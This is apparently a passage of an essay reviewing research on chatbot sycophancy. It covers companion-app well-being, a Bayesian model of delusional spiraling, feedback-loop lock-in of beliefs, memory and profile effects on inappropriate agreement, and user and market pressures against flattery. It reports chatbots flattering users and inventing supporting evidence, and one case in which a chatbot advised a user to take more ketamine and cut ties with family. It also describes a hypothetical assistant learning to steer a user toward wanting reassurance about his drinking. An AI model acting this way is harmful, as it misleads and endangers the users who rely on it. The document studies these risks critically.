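*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, for about a year. It reports that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being through less contact with other people. But the study didn't assign anyone to use the service, and people who are becoming isolated may turn to chatbots for that reason. Only 439 of the 1,182 original participants answered the second survey. The researchers applied a statistical correction for the dropouts, but it can't fully make up for losing nearly two-thirds of the sample.

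Neither study can distinguish a habit of chatting, which the economists' habit stock would capture, from a change in the kind of company people want, and neither varied how the chatbot was trained.

### A rational user and a flattering chatbot

Some people have become dangerously sure of outlandish ideas after long conversations with chatbots. Eugene Torres, an accountant who first used one for office work, came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites a project that has documented almost 300 such cases. Case reports can't show what would have happened to these people without a chatbot, so the paper uses a model to study the mechanism.

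A user starts out 50% confident in a true claim, such as that vaccines are safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

1. The user voices an opinion. If she is 70% confident of one side, she voices that side 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks up two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of favouring the truth and a 40% chance of favouring the falsehood.
3. With probability $\pi$ the chatbot flatters her, reporting whatever would best support the opinion she voiced and inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
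4. The user revises her confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. She assumes that the chatbot never flatters.

Each reply multiplies her odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other. If $p$ is her confidence in the falsehood, the chance that the next reply supports it is

$$\pi p + 0.4\,(1-\pi)$$

Suppose the chatbot flatters her half the time. At the start, the chance of a misleading reply is 0.45, so she is slightly more likely to move toward the truth. But one misleading reply raises $p$ to 0.6, where the chance is exactly one half, and a second raises $p$ to 0.69, where the chance is about 0.55. From there, the replies tend to confirm the mistake. She reaches 99% confidence in it after twelve more misleading replies than truthful ones.

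Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of $\pi$ and counted how often the user reached 99% confidence in the falsehood. This hardly ever happened when the chatbot never flattered her, but it happened in half of the conversations when the chatbot always did. Even a chatbot that flattered in 10% of its replies produced significantly more delusions than an impartial one. The chatbot isn't designed to convince her of anything, but her beliefs drift because it chooses flattering replies one at a time to please her, as Jiang and colleagues' Oracle chose its top five items.

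Stopping the chatbot from inventing evidence makes delusions rarer but doesn't prevent them. A chatbot that always flatters can still support a user who is sure of the falsehood in 64% of its replies without lying, because at least one of the two true pieces of evidence favours the falsehood that often.

Warning the user also helps. Chandra and colleagues told her fully how the chatbot might behave and let her work out from its replies how often it flattered. She went wrong much less often, though still more often than with an impartial chatbot when $\pi$ was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5, the flattery was easy to spot. With this informed user, a chatbot that selected true facts did more damage than one that invented facts, probably because its bias was harder to detect.

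The model probably overstates the danger for most people because the user in it learns about the world only from the chatbot. A friend or doctor who supplied a few honest pieces of evidence would make a long run of misleading replies less likely. The paper treats its parameters as plausible but arbitrary, and tests no real users. But few people reason as well as the user in the model, and Torres carried on even after he came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him.

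### Learning from people it has influenced

Chandra and colleagues' chatbot behaves the same way throughout. A real assistant also learns from new data, some of it from people whose views earlier versions have influenced. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this feedback loop could fix a whole population in a false belief.

In their model, people try to estimate an unknown number. Each makes noisy measurements and also consults an assistant, which forms its own estimate by combining everyone's. People take the assistant's estimate as independent evidence although it already contains their own, so they count the same evidence twice. The assistant then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it back. If there are $N-1$ people, the assistant trusts each of them to degree $\lambda_1$, and each trusts the assistant to degree $\lambda_2$, then everyone's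 estimates fail to reach the truth when

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1 \lambda_2 > 1.$$

The left-hand side is the factor by which recycled evidence grows on each pass through the loop. With 100 people and both kinds of trust at 0.1, it is exactly 1, and people still find the truth. With both at 0.11, it is 1.21, so the recycled evidence grows exponentially and overwhelms new measurements, which accumulate at a steady rate. Hardt's video platform had a similar threshold.

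Qiu and colleagues point out that having millions of users may not be enough to meet the condition, because people and systems give each individual less weight in a larger group. The model leaves out conversations between people and anything the assistant learns from other sources, either of which could break the loop.

One study analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over a year with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a public website. It measured how varied the concepts in people's messages were, concentrating on the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion. If newer models feed people's own ideas back to them, variety should start to fall faster when the site switches to a new version. On the main measure, this happened at all three switches that could be tested.

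The rest of the evidence is mixed. Over the whole year, variety in these value-laden concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. At one of the switches, the result depended on the measure. The researchers also tracked the heaviest 1% of users individually, which helps to distinguish people changing their minds from a change in who visits the site. Among these users, variety fell after new versions on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant.

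A new version can also change what people type for reasons unrelated to the loop, perhaps because it is better at some tasks. The researchers don't know whether OpenAI trained the new versions on data from these users. They call their results early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Even a clear drop would show only that people asked about fewer things, not that they believed fewer things.

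### Does memory lengthen the horizon?

Many assistants now keep notes about their users between conversations. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) hypothesize that this memory could strengthen the feedback loop between an assistant and its user by carrying the assistant's inferences about the user from one session to the next.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested whether giving an assistant information about a user makes it more likely to agree when it shouldn't. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages from invented people, each designed to lead an assistant to agree with something it ought to question. They sent the messages to 14 models, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the sender. Placing the profile just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate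 agreement by 7 percentage points on average. A profile of somebody else made little difference. When a long conversation about science and coding came between the profile and the message, the total increase shrank to 2.4 points.

The rate rose for every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude Opus 4.6) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). OpenAI had said of its own product that memory made flattery worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase.

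The experiment tested single replies to prepared messages, so it shows that information about a person makes models more agreeable, but not that it makes them plan further ahead. Whether an assistant with memory plans ahead depends on its training. Suppose it notes that a user responds well to reassurance about his drinking. A week later it uses the note to reassure him again and gets a thumbs up. If training credits that rating only to the second reply, the assistant has no incentive to write the note to win later approval, although the note still makes the second reply worse. If training scores the whole series of conversations, the rating also rewards the note, and the assistant could learn to steer the user toward wanting reassurance.

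Memory lets an assistant's replies affect later conversations, but it doesn't necessarily make the assistant optimize for longer-term outcomes. A developer that chose between memory features by comparing how much people use them over several weeks would introduce that longer horizon. Memory can also supply the cues that Williams and colleagues' model used to identify the 2% of users who would reward harmful replies.

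### What pulls the other way

People don't always reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also graded replies from three public collections of human judgments. In most pairs from two of the collections, and in 40% of pairs from the third, the two replies were equally agreeable. Where they differed, people chose the more agreeable reply more often, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The user was often right, so agreement was appropriate.

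When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gaps differed widely between datasets. The more agreeable reply had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on replies to their own questions, and a disadvantage of 2.3 points in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people are most biased when they rate answers to their own prompts, but the datasets also differ in other ways. For example, Arena voters usually compare replies from two different models.

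Avoiding user ratings wouldn't remove the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using another AI as the judge, with written criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when the criteria stressed these values and 36.9% when they stressed the opposite. The researchers chose these values because they seemed likely to increase inappropriate agreement, and randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

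Many users notice flattery and dislike it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied posts and comments from a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. Some users tested the assistant by proposing deliberately bad ideas, comparing its answers with a rival's or pretending to be someone else. Others wrote instructions telling it to be more critical. One user who relied on ChatGPT for a startup complained that it approved of every suggestion, however weak.

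Customers like that give a developer a commercial reason to be accurate, since they pay for advice they can act on. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, platforms that charge a fixed price have no reason to make their services addictive, and a flat subscription is closer to that case than advertising is. Developers have also made public commitments. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy, although that rule was already in place when the company released the April update.

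A model can be built that rarely agrees with users inappropriately. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test, the 14 models did so at rates from 0.2% to 47.9% when given no profile. The test compared several companies' models at one time, so it can't show whether assistants are improving.

A developer that cuts flattery will still disappoint some people. Anderson and colleagues note that users complained when ChatGPT was too affirming and complained again when it turned cold. Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming replies for emotional support. The support may benefit some of them, but other users in the same discussions worried that these people were the most likely to become dependent on it.
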